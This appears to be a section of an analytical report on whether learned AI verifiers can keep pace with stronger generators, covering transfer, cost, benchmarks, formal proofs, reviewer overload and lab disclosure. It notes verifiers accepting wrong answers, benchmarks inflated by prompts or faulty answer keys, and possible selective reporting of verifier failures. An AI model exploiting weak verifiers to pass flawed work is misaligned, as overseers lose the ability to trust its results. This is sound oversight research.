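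Researchers can test whether a verifier can keep up with stronger generators by holding the verifier and problems fixed, using increasingly strong generators, and recording the share of wrong answers the verifier rejects. In the earlier comparison by Zhou and colleagues, this share fell from 68% to 17% in mathematics. On hard problems, verifiers that were better at solving problems were hardly better at judging answers. Their balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%.

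Newer results are similar, though the disadvantage depends on the task. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones using explanations from seven models. The most accurate models tended to rank among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), models of the same size from different families checked multiple-choice answers as well as a much stronger model did. A stronger verifier did help on open-ended trivia questions, probably because it knew facts the generator lacked.

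Some evidence also suggests that checking remains easier than solving near the limit of a model's ability. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and all three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that gets most steps right can score well by accepting nearly every step, so this comparison doesn't show how many of the wrong steps the models caught.

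Forecasters should consider lasting self-improvement more likely if a fixed verifier rejects about the same share of errors from several successive generators. If the share keeps falling, developers will have to improve the verifier each round to keep the loop as reliable as it was.

### Transfer to new fields

To measure how well a verifier's training transfers to a new field, developers test three versions in that field: one untrained, one trained only on other fields, and one trained on the field itself. They measure transfer as the second version's improvement over the untrained one, divided by the third version's improvement.

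Published results usually lack the third version. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, training reduced false acceptances by two-thirds on competition proofs but by only about a tenth on research-level proofs, which the training had not covered. The two kinds of proof are closely related, so even less of the improvement would probably carry over from mathematics to business strategy.

Even within software, verifiers' accuracy varies widely. The verifiers in *VerifierBench* accepted an average of 79% of good solutions when they only had to check which functions an agent called. They accepted 40% of good solutions for code changes and 28% for tasks judged by the agent's actions and the effects of those actions on a software environment.

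The clearest evidence for a broad jump would be a single verifier whose false acceptance rate fell sharply at the same time in several fields it wasn't trained on. If each field still needed its own experts, tests or rubrics, gains would probably arrive one field at a time.

### Cost per verdict

The price of a verifier's verdict is useful only alongside the costs of producing the work and having a human check it. Plesner and colleagues measured that price for rubric scoring of medical replies. At the prices they recorded, scoring 1,000 tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Google's open model Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with OpenAI's GPT oss 20B. Claude Opus 4.6 also used more tokens per task, but most of the difference came from its higher price per token.

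They then trained small Qwen models with several verifiers in medicine, law and finance. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of one point below those trained with the best verifier tested, and Gemma cost 98.8% less than the frontier judges that graded the results. They didn't train models with those frontier judges, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma was as good for training as the judges. Verifiers that agreed more with the frontier judges didn't always produce better models. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37 on the medical tasks, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok.

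As a rough comparison, a specialist who earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes per check would cost about $17 per verdict, around 125 times as much as Claude and 37,000 times as much as Gemma. If 1% of attempts are good and a person rechecks everything the verifier accepts, the human checks cost about $410 per good result with Kimi K3's error rates and $130 with GPT-5.6-sol's. At these prices, making the verifier more accurate saves far more than making its verdicts cheaper could.

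The cost of each attempt can reverse the choice between the two. GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers reject more good work, so it takes about 176 attempts to get each good result accepted, compared with 142 for Kimi K3's. If an attempt costs more than about $8, the extra attempts cost more than the human checks that GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers save. Rejecting good work is therefore also a serious fault when each attempt is an expensive experiment.

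Learned verifiers can already judge work against written criteria cheaply, so further price cuts alone should hardly change a forecast. A large fall in the total cost per confirmed good result would matter more, especially for research proposals.

### What current benchmarks leave out

No major benchmark covers all six quantities. The table includes RubricEval, a 2026 test of rubric judges described in *Checking the Checkers*, and proof grading from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026). Balanced accuracy gives good and bad work equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

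| Benchmark | Work judged | Result in 2026 | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifierBench | Agents' tool calls, actions and code changes | 66.2 out of 100 for the best set-up | Real success rate, training pressure |
| Proof grading | Models' proofs of olympiad-level problems | 77% to 88% balanced accuracy | Real success rate, training pressure, other fields |
| RubricEval | Disputed criteria in rubrics | 56% to 85% balanced accuracy across 18 judges | Real success rate, training pressure |
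| TASTE | Pairs of research proposals | 60%, against 77% for experts | False acceptance rate, training pressure |

Benchmark scores can rise for reasons other than better judgement. The best result on *VerifierBench* came from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 12 points higher with Anthropic's own agent software than with a common set. In proof grading, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by up to 27% because the model rejected too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues also raised small models' accuracy by up to nine points by combining twelve verdicts from eight different prompts. Users benefit from this improvement, but it came from organising the models' existing ability better, without new training.

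A benchmark's own verifiers and answer keys also need to be checked. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and removed 45 because the original verifiers or answer keys were faulty. They discarded all 37 tasks from one source, 35 of them because the source's software counted skipped tests as passed.

### Cheaper proofs of software

One sign outside benchmarks is that formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, is taking less human labor. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had produced security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the system turned the libraries' existing tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of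 up to 64 megabytes could make the test programs crash. It also found hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed. In a separate project on translating between two formal languages, Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification.

The costs aren't directly comparable because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while these proofs mainly rule out certain crashes. The saving also came from better proof-writing, not better learned verifiers, though it does reduce the need for learned verifiers in software.

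Deciding what to prove still takes judgement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they benefit if this expertise is valued, but Keles (2026) also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs. A more relevant sign of better learned verifiers would be models that reliably notice when a specification omits something users need.

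### Overloaded reviewers

AI-assisted work is putting growing pressure on human review. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even though the conference limited each author to five papers. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

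This suggests that producing plausible papers has become easier more quickly than checking them has. But submissions could also be rising because the field is growing, or because authors expect more competition and submit more often. The new rules make the counts harder to compare from year to year, and a later fall in submissions could mean only that the limits worked.

Conferences are also starting to use AI to check papers. In 2027, every paper submitted to AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, receives an AI-generated review of its factual correctness. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI to speed up research and make reviewing faster and better. Adoption is only weak evidence that AI reviews are reliable, because conferences may be using them to make up for a shortage of reviewers. Better evidence would be a published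 count of how many serious errors the AI reviews found, how many they missed and how many of their objections were wrong.

Software maintainers could face a similar backlog as AI systems report more flaws. The backlog may grow because people can't check the reports quickly enough, or because improved verifiers confirm more real flaws than maintainers have time to repair. To distinguish these cases, observers need to know what share of reports are false and how much time maintainers spend on checking and on repair.

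### Spending on experts and training environments

If learned verifiers could replace expert judgement, AI companies should need to pay for fewer expert judgements for each new skill. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes expert-labelled data as expensive and hard to scale, so companies have a strong reason to switch to learned verifiers. Hand-built training environments are a similar expense. Reed's example of an engineer spending a week on one environment gives a baseline for labour, though not for a company's total spending.

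Total spending could mislead in either direction. It might fall because AI systems build the environments, as Greenblatt says they increasingly do, while people still supply the standards for judging the work, or because a company has stopped working on a difficult field. It might rise because a good verifier makes expert labels more valuable and companies buy more of them. Expert hours per unit of improvement on an independent test would be more informative.

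### What laboratories would see first

AI companies can compare a verifier's scores with expert audits throughout training, even for models they never release. They also know how often staff overrule the verifier, how many expert hours a new skill requires, and whether last year's verifier can judge this year's generator. Outsiders would see lower prices, better products or less hiring months later, and each could have other causes.

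Chen and colleagues note that research on self-improvement inside the leading companies is visible only through what those companies choose to publish. Published results could therefore understate or overstate progress on verifiers. A company might hide a successful verifier to protect its lead, or report a good benchmark score without mentioning that the verifier failed in training. Outside evaluators can help, but the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show that the public may not see the evidence evaluators consider most informative.

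Companies could disclose more without revealing how their verifiers work. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with an independent measure of quality. Companies would find it harder to select only favourable results if an outside evaluator chose and graded the sample.
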